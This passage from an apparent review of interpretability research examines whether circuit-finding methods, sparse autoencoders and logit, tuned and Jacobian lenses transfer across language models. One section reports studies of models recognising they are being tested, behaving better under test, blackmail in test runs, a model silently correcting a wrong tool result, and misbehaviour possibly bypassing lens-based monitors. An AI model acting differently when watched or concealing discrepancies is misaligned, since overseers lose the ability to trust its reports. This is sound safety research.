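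Some of the overlap between circuits would occur whatever the tasks were. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. A circuit with ten per cent of the components has 23. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20, giving a J of at least 20/26, or 0.77. Without knowing how much overlap unrelated tasks would give, a researcher has no better reason to infer a shared mechanism from high overlap than to infer separate mechanisms from low overlap.

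When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the circuits became specific to their tasks, but a task's circuit included a median of only 3.9% of the neurons chosen for a single prompt.

Some variation between searches isn't noise. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a mistake that Llama 3.1 8B makes. Putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to continue with "Tokyo", although the answer is "Beijing". For each of 19 types of relation, such as country and capital or part and whole, they searched for heads that contribute to this mistake. Each search returned a different set of 80 heads, which is consistent with every relation having its own mechanism.

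Each set's score measures how far switching it off restored the model's preference for the right answer, where 1 means a full recovery and higher values mean a stronger preference than before. Sets found for a single type of relation averaged 1.40, and one set found on a mixture of relations averaged 1.46. Heads found repeatedly in separate searches scored 1.35, and heads found rarely scored 0.08. The lists therefore share a group of heads that accounts for most of the effect. But a set worked best on the relation it came from, and better on related types than on unrelated ones, so some of the differences between the lists are real.

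### Measuring variation before comparing models

Before comparing two models, a researcher therefore needs to know how much the circuit varies within each one. This means repeating the search on new prompts, using the same method for both models and, if possible, checking the result with a second method. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

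Two ACDC runs on a single checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B would be expected to give a J of about 0.385. If someone ran ACDC once on each of two checkpoints and got 0.37, that would be no evidence that the circuit changed during training, though a J that low might seem to show that most of it had. The problem is smaller for studies that measure every head separately. Yao and colleagues, for example, saw one head's score fall from 49% to 4% during training, and that result doesn't depend on which redundant edges an algorithm kept.

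Within one model, the most convincing test was to run a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another. Researchers can't do this with two separately trained models, because an edge in the first has no known counterpart in the second.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva propose a way around this problem. They cite the results of Méloux and colleagues as a reason not to compare single circuits, and compare families of variants instead. They call two models interpretively equivalent if the models implement the same algorithm. For models A and B, the congruity test outlined earlier works as follows:

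1. Make two variants of A, called A₁ and A₂, that should preserve its algorithm, and two variants of B, called B₁ and B₂.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. To find the distance between two variants, fit linear maps that predict each one's activations from the other's, and measure the error.
4. Add 1 to the total s if A₁ is at least as close to A₂ as it is to B₁. Add another 1 if B₁ is at least as close to B₂ as it is to A₁.
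5. Repeat this for n rounds and calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the activations can't distinguish the models, each comparison is like a coin toss, s/n is about 1, and congruity is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its own sibling, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the sibling is closer in 11 of them, congruity is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9, and if it is closer in 19, congruity is 0.1.

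The hard-coded networks described earlier, which check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, served as the calibration. Two of the four sorting solutions differ only in what they check after sorting. One checks that neighbouring numbers are equally spaced, and the other that odd and even numbers alternate. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. The average of 0.43 given earlier for the sorting solutions means that the sibling was closer in just under 80% of comparisons. The average of 0.01 between the sorting and counting solutions means that it was closer in nearly all of them. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could therefore measure degrees of similarity.

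They then applied the test to indirect-object identification, with ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than this pattern would suggest, Pythia 160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small, and they could not explain why. They conclude that Pythia 2.8B is interpretively equivalent to Pythia 160M on this task, so interpreting the smaller model would have been enough.

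The result fits what earlier studies found about these models, but the families also differ in training data and other design choices, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. These differences seem to matter, because congruity groups GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 small even though one part of its circuit is closer to Pythia's. GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models have heads that lower the wrong name's logit, while the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's. Congruity may reflect the model family, or a description of the algorithm too coarse to include these heads.

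The calibration also doesn't fully carry over, because the variants were made in different ways. For the hard-coded solutions, Sun and Toneva trained new networks of various sizes to follow the same algorithm. For the language models, they kept the original weights and replaced the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped.

### What congruity takes for granted

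This second procedure relies on circuits that other researchers had already found. Sun and Toneva argue that the test needs only a list of individually unimportant components, not a full circuit, and that fast scoring methods can supply this list.

Redundancy makes this riskier than it sounds. In the earlier example, e₁ and e₂ are each unimportant alone, but removing both breaks the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers matter little until something removes the main ones. A variant that lacks several such components may fail the task or solve it by another route, and checking its accuracy would reveal only the failure. Different searches can also return different circuits, and therefore different lists of heads that seem safe to alter. A fair test of congruity's robustness would repeat the measurement with lists from several searches and see whether the scores change.

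The test also assumes that a linear map is the right way to compare activations. Two models could follow the same steps but have low congruity because no linear map can convert one model's intermediate results into the other's. Sun and Toneva say that one could first transform the activations in a more complex way, but this makes the result depend on the transformation. With too few inputs, the test could also give high scores to unrelated models. If each of the 200 sentences supplies one vector, an unrestricted linear map from GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, could fit almost any other model's activations perfectly. The low scores between families suggest that this didn't happen, but the results can still depend heavily on how the maps are fitted.

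Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activations can establish. In simplified form, one of them is

distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

The distance on the left is between the sets of networks that implement each algorithm. Each κ is the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same algorithm. A loose description, such as "sort the list, then check it", fits many different networks, so its κ is large. The limit is then loose too, and it doesn't guarantee that two models' algorithms are close even if their activations are nearly identical.

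A score near the middle of the scale is also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva used congruity to compare next-word prediction on ordinary text with part-of-speech tagging in GPT-2. The score was 0.48, slightly higher than the average among the four sorting solutions, although the two tasks need not share an algorithm.

A better calibration would keep the family fixed and change only the mechanism. The two-rule transformers of Bayat Makou and colleagues would allow this, because each one copies under one cue and uses a memorised table under the other, and the prompts differ by only one token. Congruity should be low between the two rules and high between two models trained from different seeds when both follow the same rule.

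## Whether methods built on small models work on large ones

Researchers developed ACDC, activation patching and the congruity test on networks small enough to check the results in other ways. When someone reports that such a method "works" on a large model, the claim can refer to any of four grades of success:

| Grade | What has to be true | Example of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The method runs on the large model with affordable compute and labour | Ablating every pair of heads takes too many runs |
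| Own checks | The results pass the tests that they passed on the small model | The chosen heads matter no more than random ones |
| Prediction | The explanation predicts what the model does on new inputs or under new interventions | It holds only for prompts with the original format |
| Usefulness | The method beats simpler tools at a practical task | A plain classifier detects harmful requests just as well |

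Method transfer, as defined earlier, requires only the first two conditions. Xu's method, which screens heads by their attention and then ablates them, largely meets both on models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. A tool can help even if nobody knows why it works, so usefulness doesn't depend on prediction. A correct explanation may also have no practical use.

### Chinchilla 70B

In 2023, when most detailed circuits came from models the size of GPT-2 small, Lieberum and colleagues applied the same techniques to Chinchilla 70B. They chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models can't do them. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the right letter only 26% of the time, but it scores 32% when judged by which answer's text it assigns the highest probability, so part of its difficulty is with the letters. The team also wrote questions that require no knowledge, only matching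 a given word to one of four options. Only the largest model did better than guessing. The team could therefore reuse the methods developed on small models, but the smaller Chinchilla had no working circuit for this task to carry over.

They first calculated how much each component directly adds to the logits of A, B, C and D, then subtracted the average of the four. If a head adds 2.0 to B, 0.4 to A, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to D, the average is 0.7, and its net effect on B is 1.3. Over 128 questions from six subjects that Chinchilla is good at, 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of all the positive direct effect on the right letter.

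The 80% leaves out components that consistently lower the right letter's score, and it isn't a share of the model's accuracy. To test the 45 components as a group, the team ran the model on one question but replaced these components' outputs with those from another question. The model then mostly gave the answer to the other question, with most of its normal accuracy. This is a good result on the method's own check, but it covers only the end of the circuit and only subjects where the model does well.

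Some of the 32 heads, such as 40.62, are "correct letter" heads. At the final token, they attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Which letter they attend to depends on information that other heads, mainly 24.18, have copied from the text of that answer. The queries and keys of a correct letter head have 128 dimensions, but the team compressed them to three without losing performance on the questions.

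Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing line breaks with semicolons or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference, as the guess predicts. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, so that test provides little evidence about the guess.

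The geometry of the queries and keys suggests why the explanation only partly holds. With random letters, they point in roughly the same directions as before but are shorter. Attention depends on their product, so if each shrinks to 60% of its length, the signal that separates the right label from the others shrinks to 36%. The heads evidently represent something about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

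The company that owned the model had enough compute to run the method, but it took a lot of labour, so the paper calls for more automation. The paper didn't test whether the circuit helps with any practical task.

### How self-repair hides important components

The results for single components were less consistent. Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 separately and measured its total effect, which includes the responses of later components. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The team had no satisfying explanation, but thought later parts of the model might be weakening logits that were too strong. Some results for individual letters were also confusing, and the team suspected backup behaviour of the kind Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small.

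In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied such self-repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated. Late MLP blocks that normally suppress the most probable token also did so less after an ablation. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause, can't be the whole explanation.

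Part of the compensation needs no backup component. Before the model calculates its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, and removing a head that adds 1.4 to the right answer's logit shortens the stream to 9.5. Rescaling then makes every other component's contribution about 5% larger (10/9.5). If the other components were adding 8.0 to that logit, they now add 8.42, and the extra 0.42 makes up 30% of the 1.4 lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that rescaling can restore up to about that share of a head's direct effect. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was imperfect and varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

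A small loss under ablation is therefore as ambiguous in a large model as it was for Pythia's name movers. A large direct effect also doesn't show that the model needs the component. Removing a group of components, and comparing the result with removing random groups of the same size, comes closer to testing whether the model needs them, as long as the group being tested includes the backups.

### Sparse autoencoders, from 512 neurons to GPT-4

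One head or MLP block can do many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide smaller units with a single meaning each. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the standard form. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes

features: z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction: ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where σ is a simple nonlinear function and z has far more entries than h. Training minimises

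‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (a penalty for having many active features)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. If training works, a researcher can read an activation as, say, "4 parts French text, 2 parts city names" instead of a list of several thousand numbers.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split the activity of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

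In May 2024, the same group at Anthropic applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all trained on one middle layer of the model. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 at OpenAI.

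The method therefore ran on two of the largest models of its time, and its features still looked meaningful. It did less well on the other check, reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million. Anthropic said that finding all of the model's features this way would take far more compute than it took to train the model.

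In 2025, several groups tested whether sparse autoencoder features are useful, and simpler methods mostly did better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 towards a concept and of detecting concepts in text. Writing an instruction in the prompt was the best way to steer the models. For detection, it was enough to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders did clearly worse than the best methods on both tasks.

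Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. They included conditions where the features ought to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful requests generalised better to new kinds of request than probes built on a few autoencoder features. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

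Researchers have replied to the negative results in two ways. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that earlier tests chose features by the text that activates them, and that such features may have little effect on the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that autoencoders are still useful for discovering unknown concepts. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know which concept to look for, while an autoencoder can turn up a concept that nobody thought of.

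The second reply seems right about what the tests measured, since all of them began with a list of known concepts. A fair test of usefulness would therefore also have to count discoveries, which is harder than measuring accuracy. The negative results are not evidence that the method stops working as models grow, because the tests used mid-sized open models and nobody had first shown that autoencoders beat simpler tools on small ones.

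### Attribution graphs

Features show what a model represents but not how it gets from one representation to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects them into attribution graphs, each of which describes one prompt:

1. Train transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, using a few active features.
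2. Run the model on the prompt and substitute these features for the MLP blocks. Error terms make up for whatever the features miss.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate.
4. Remove the features that hardly affect the output, and group similar ones by hand.
5. Test the graph by changing features in the original model.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. If the model gets the answer this way, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. This is success at the third grade, because the graph predicted the result of an intervention not used to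 build it.

But Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, on prompts they chose, so the rate may be lower for prompts that come up in practice. Even a successful graph covers only part of the mechanism. In an 18-layer model, the features without error terms matched the original model's next token on only about half of the test prompts. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does, which is most of what a researcher wants to know about name movers.

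Searching for circuits built from features also takes more computation. With 16,384 features at each of two points in a model, there are about 268 million possible connections, compared with ten thousand pairs of heads in all of GPT-2 small. Yin and colleagues therefore don't use interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations in one run per prompt, then fits a regression that predicts later features from earlier ones and penalises every connection it uses. EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section, needs two forward runs and one backward run per prompt.

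Yin and colleagues report that CircuitLasso recovers known circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG with much less compute, in 16 synthetic networks and on indirect-object identification, and they applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their analysis guarantees the saving in compute only when prompts are long enough, and the required length rises with the square of the number of points studied. The method relies on correlations and doesn't test them by intervention. If one feature drives two others but isn't in the data, the regression can connect those two directly. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies rather than a measurement of causal effects, so a researcher still has to test the important connections by intervention.

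### The logit lens and two repairs

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for GPT-2, requires much less computation. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the model's final rescaling and last matrix to it, skipping the layers in between. This gives a ranking of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, the ranking often approaches the final answer gradually from layer to layer.

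*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gives poor results on other model families, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The lens depends on a direction having the same meaning in a middle layer as in the last one, but nothing in training requires this. Belrose and colleagues addressed the problem by training a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant, to bring the middle layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. This tuned lens gave more accurate predictions on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

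The repair works for predicting the output, but many researchers want to know what the model computes on the way there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the two lenses with a third one of their own on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens also uses a matrix for each layer but doesn't train it to predict anything. The matrix J contains the average effect of a tiny change in the stream at this layer on the final stream, at the same position and all later ones:

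J = average of ∂(final stream) / ∂(stream at this layer)

They took the average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The example in the last column is a question that the model answers with "red" by way of "Mars", and depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last:

| Lens | What it does to the stream h before the last matrix | Readings on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | rescale h | Fragments of words below depth 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
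| Tuned | rescale Ah + b | "red" from depth 38 onwards |
| Jacobian | rescale Jh | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

(A and b are the trained translation.)

The tuned lens skips the intermediate step because it learned to predict the output from any available information. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains that a trained translation finds whatever tends to follow when a model is thinking about basketball, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. The Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to output if it thought about basketball very slightly more, which excludes further steps.

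Gurnee and colleagues also wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens found this concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens was trained to agree with the model's final output, and on that measure it was best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. In the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens can therefore score well on this measure without giving a researcher any information about the prompt.

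### Testing the Jacobian lens on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with some on Opus 4.6. A list of plausible words isn't evidence that the model uses those concepts, so they intervened on the concepts directly. The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each direction an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

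For "(4+17)\*2+7=", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order, along with "doubled". If the model really calculates the answer in these steps, every swap should have a particular result:

| Swap | Implied calculation | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

In all three cases, the implied answer went from a negligible probability to the model's first choice. The last two swaps are the most convincing because they insert the same number, 63, but lead to different answers, since different steps remain. This wouldn't happen if the swaps merely pushed the model towards saying a number.

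Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in a form the lens can't detect. That agrees with other results in the paper. The words the lens finds active account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. When the team used them to build an attribution graph, most of the influence on the output passed through the unexplained remainder, and the graph was much less complete than one made from transcoder features. The lens can also identify only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

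The lens takes little compute, and its explanations sometimes predict the results of new interventions, but its usefulness is harder to test. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor, itself a Claude model, six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally. In one transcript, a calculator tool returned a wrong result, and Opus 4.6 reported the right number without mentioning the discrepancy. The auditor could look up activations with one of three tools: the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, a trained model that describes an activation in sentences.

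The auditor with the Jacobian lens did modestly better than the one with the sparse autoencoder in four comparisons and worse in one. It roughly matched the auditor with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts and was clearly worse on the other two, with average scores of 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9 out of 10. But the right answers came from an earlier study that used natural-language autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage. Because all three auditors had an interpretability tool, the comparison doesn't show how much an auditor would have found from the transcripts alone, which is the baseline an interpretability method has to beat.

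Anthropic has also used such methods to check whether its models recognise that they are being tested, which matters because a model might behave better in a test than in use. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the company reported that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed representations of this kind, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests.

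The Jacobian lens can measure the same thing with less compute. Gurnee and colleagues scored positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation", relative to a hundred unrelated words. They compared these scores with the results of a natural-language autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. When a flagged position was paired with an unflagged one, the flagged position had the higher score 85% of the time.

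That agreement is well above chance, but flagged positions are too rare for the score to make a practical alarm. A threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions might also catch about 25% of the others, which would give 158 hits and more than 23,000 false alarms. The false alarms are only false by the standard of the other tool, whose own accuracy is uncertain. In a second test, the team rewrote prompts from 11 test suites to look more like real use. The average score fell on all 11, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

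Nanda objects to one use of the lens, in which researchers suppress words such as "fake" inside the model and it then misbehaves more. He argues that they may only have stopped the model from saying those words, which may change how it acts whether or not it had a hidden belief about being tested. He still expects some real effect, because in the original runs the model never resorted to blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test.

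He thinks the lens will be about as useful as sparse autoencoders, take fewer resources to make, and be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that basically no existing interpretability technique is more reliable. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be enough to catch misaligned behaviour, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations that the lens reads.

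### Who can check results on a closed model

To repeat these experiments on Claude, a researcher would need its weights, and Anthropic doesn't release them. Outsiders can run the same method on an open model. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
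|---|---|
| Swapping a concept that the model has chosen and is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Intermediate concepts in word associations | Low scores, but counted as a replication |
| Recalling one fact by way of another | Ambiguous |
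| Planning a rhyme; arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The ambiguous result shows how easily a swap can mislead. Suppose a model must name the capital of the country that makes champagne. Replacing "France" with another country changes the answer, which suggests that the model first works out the country. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, in which case replacing "France" also partly replaces "Paris" and could change the answer directly. On Qwen, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which fits this explanation. On Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better in the relevant layers, which is evidence against it.

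The arithmetic failure is more troublesome, since the arithmetic swaps are some of the best evidence that the lens predicts anything. Nanda thinks experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could be responsible. His team had to write new prompts for some tests and used 25 texts instead of 1,000 to calculate J, although Gurnee and colleagues found that ten are nearly as good. The arithmetic result may also be specific to Claude. We can't tell from the replication which explanation is right, because the model, the prompts and the researchers all changed.

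Computing power is less of an obstacle. Nanda's team calculated a Jacobian lens for an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 processors, using four texts, though they checked the result only lightly. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, and a public website, Neuronpedia, shows the lens on open models. Nanda also plans to use the method on Gemini, Google's closed model, where again only the company's staff could confirm what he finds.

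A replication on Qwen or Gemini would support the claim that the method transfers. The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 21, then 42, then 49 is separate and concerns one model. For now, only Anthropic and anyone it gives access to can test it. Small open models may not be good substitutes, because Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and don't know whether smaller ones have the same kind of representations.

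## How confusing the three claims overstates or understates transfer

Whether a method works on a new model and whether that model shares a mechanism with an old one are separate questions, and one experiment can answer them differently. Xu's ablations on the indirect-object task, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, give a different score for each claim:

| Claim | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The method still works | The procedure finds a group of heads that matters clearly more than random heads from the same layers | 3 of 3 models |
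| The circuit recurs | Two models have the same primary cause, the group whose removal costs the most accuracy | 0 of 3 pairs |
| The motif recurs (one step of it) | The model needs the heads that attend to the repeated name | 2 of 3 models by accuracy, 3 of 3 by logit difference |

Someone who believes interpretability results transfer can quote the first row, a sceptic can quote the second, and both would be reporting the numbers correctly.

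The first score has the strongest support. Removing the S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, or the name movers in OLMoE, lowers accuracy by 18 to 33 points, which is 2.7 to 3.9 standard deviations more than the average drop from removing random heads.

The second score depends on Pythia's previous-token heads, whose removal causes an 82-point drop. Xu's table of ten random draws has no row for them. If we count only the groups in that table, Pythia's primary cause becomes its S-inhibition heads, as in OLMo, and the score rises to 1 of 3. Removing these heads has a similar effect in both models, which each lose a little over 36% of their original accuracy. An 82-point drop is probably too large to be due to chance, so Xu is likely right that the two models rank their causes differently. But a score that compares only the top-ranked causes doesn't reflect that both models rely on S-inhibition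 heads to the same degree.

The third score depends on OLMoE, where removing these heads lowers the logit difference but not accuracy. Xu reports no random control for the logit difference, so the result for OLMoE is less certain than those for the other two models.

### When transfer looks larger than it is

In the abstract of the companion preprint, Xu writes that the recipe carries over and that a small induction circuit of three to six heads is causally necessary in every model tested. This supports the method claim and, because induction heads turned up each time, the motif claim. A reader could also wrongly quote it for the circuit claim, but a circuit with three heads can't correspond one to one with a circuit with six. On the indirect-object task, the same procedure also succeeded in every model but singled out different groups, so we can't predict what it will find in a new model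 just from knowing that it works there.

Even the method claim can overstate transfer. Xu concludes that the recipe works for all 12 combinations of task and model, but counts every outcome as a success, including "null", where the chosen heads do no better than random ones, so no result could count against the claim. Xu's criterion for a primary cause is that the loss from the chosen heads is at least three times the loss from random heads. The heads chosen in OLMo for continuing sequences such as weekdays fail this test, with a ratio of 1.4.

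The full recipe also has an earlier step, which doesn't carry over as well as the other two. It collects a head's outputs over many prompts and measures how many directions they spread across:

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction i. PR is 1 for a head that always writes along one direction and 8 for a head whose outputs spread evenly over eight. Xu adds up this measure over training and ranks the heads by the total. In six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, the ranking picked out each run's circuit without any information about the task. In the models with about a billion active parameters, the top-ranked heads are mostly ones in the first two layers that respond to content in general. Xu acknowledges this in the methods section, but a reader told only that the recipe carries over would expect all three steps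 to work equally well.

Another mistake is to treat a recurring attention pattern as a recurring cause. In three models, the strength of the name-mover attention pattern was a poor guide to the effect of removing the heads. The best name-mover candidate in Pythia attends 19.9 times as strongly to the right name as to the wrong one, compared with 7.7 times in OLMoE and 4.3 in OLMo. Yet Pythia was the only one of the three that lost no accuracy when its name movers were removed. Backup heads may have compensated for the removal in Pythia, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

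Xu makes a related mistake by describing name movers as the primary cause in both GPT-2 small and OLMoE. In GPT-2 small, these heads have the right role, but removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 5%. Xu is therefore comparing the heads' role in GPT-2 small with an ablation effect in OLMoE.

A head's label may not even carry over between tasks in one model. In Pythia 1B, head 8.5 is one of five heads whose removal lowers the score by 69 points when the model completes a date range. On the task about who lives in which city, it is one of five heads whose individual removal by Xu raises accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Two of the other four heads in the city task, 8.7 and 12.1, are among the S-inhibition candidates for the indirect-object task, where removing the group of candidates lowers the score by 33 points. If a head can support one task and interfere with another in the same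 model, a transfer claim also has to name the task.

### Can Pythia 160M stand in for Pythia 2.8B?

Researchers also overstate transfer when they treat a shared motif as a shared circuit. Sun and Toneva cite Merullo and colleagues as finding that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit. The two models share most of the roles, but head 19.1 improves the medium model's performance, while its counterparts in the small model hurt performance.

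Sun and Toneva go further, remarking that it is enough to interpret Pythia 160M instead of Pythia 2.8B on the indirect-object task. They cite Tigges and colleagues for the finding that both models share the same interpretation. But Tigges and colleagues also found that the smaller model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads present in the larger models' circuits.

Suppose a researcher had studied only the smaller model and used it to predict the larger one:

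| Prediction for Pythia 2.8B | Correct? |
|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads act directly on the answer | Yes |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Yes |
| Induction heads alone tell the S-inhibition heads which name is repeated | No, duplicate-token heads contribute too |
| Each role has about as many heads as in the small model | Probably not, because circuits tend to grow with the model |

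The first two predictions would save the researcher a good deal of work, but the third could lead to a failed intervention. If the researcher removed the larger model's induction heads to stop it from detecting the repeated name, the duplicate-token heads might still pass on the information. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have no reason to expect the problem.

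Sun and Toneva's own theory explains why their conclusion needs a qualification. They define an interpretation relative to a chosen set of high-level variables, each standing for one or more parts of the network. The two Pythia models can agree if one variable represents "which name is repeated", however the model works that out, but they differ if induction heads and duplicate-token heads each get their own variable. The definition requires this choice, but Sun and Toneva don't say which variables they assume when they remark that the smaller model is enough.

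The congruity scores don't settle the question either. The average of 0.73 within the Pythia family means that a model's variant was closer to its own sibling in about 64% of comparisons, versus 50% by chance. The average also covers all pairs in the family, so it doesn't measure this pair specifically.

Tigges and colleagues write more cautiously that smaller models can "sometimes provide insights applicable to larger models", which is consistent with the missing heads.

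### When transfer looks smaller than it is

The simplest way to understate transfer is to treat different head numbers as different mechanisms. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories with inserted sentences that state a secret code and later ask for it. The model learned to recall the code in all six runs, but used different heads in each. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer made no difference.

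Head numbers are arbitrary, so the six lists don't show that there are six mechanisms. A layer in this model has 16 heads, so there are 1,820 ways to choose four. Even if every run had learned the same four-head mechanism in the first layer, any two runs would have only a 1 in 1,820 chance of sharing all four numbers.

Variation between searches can have the same effect, as it did with the copying circuits that seemed to specialise in rare or common words. Tigges and colleagues may have had a milder form of this problem when they compared the circuit components at each Pythia checkpoint with those at the end of training. The overlap fluctuated, and they concluded that components were swapping at every checkpoint. But they searched for the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of the model's performance, so a tiny change in the score of a component near the cut-off can add it to the circuit or remove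 it.

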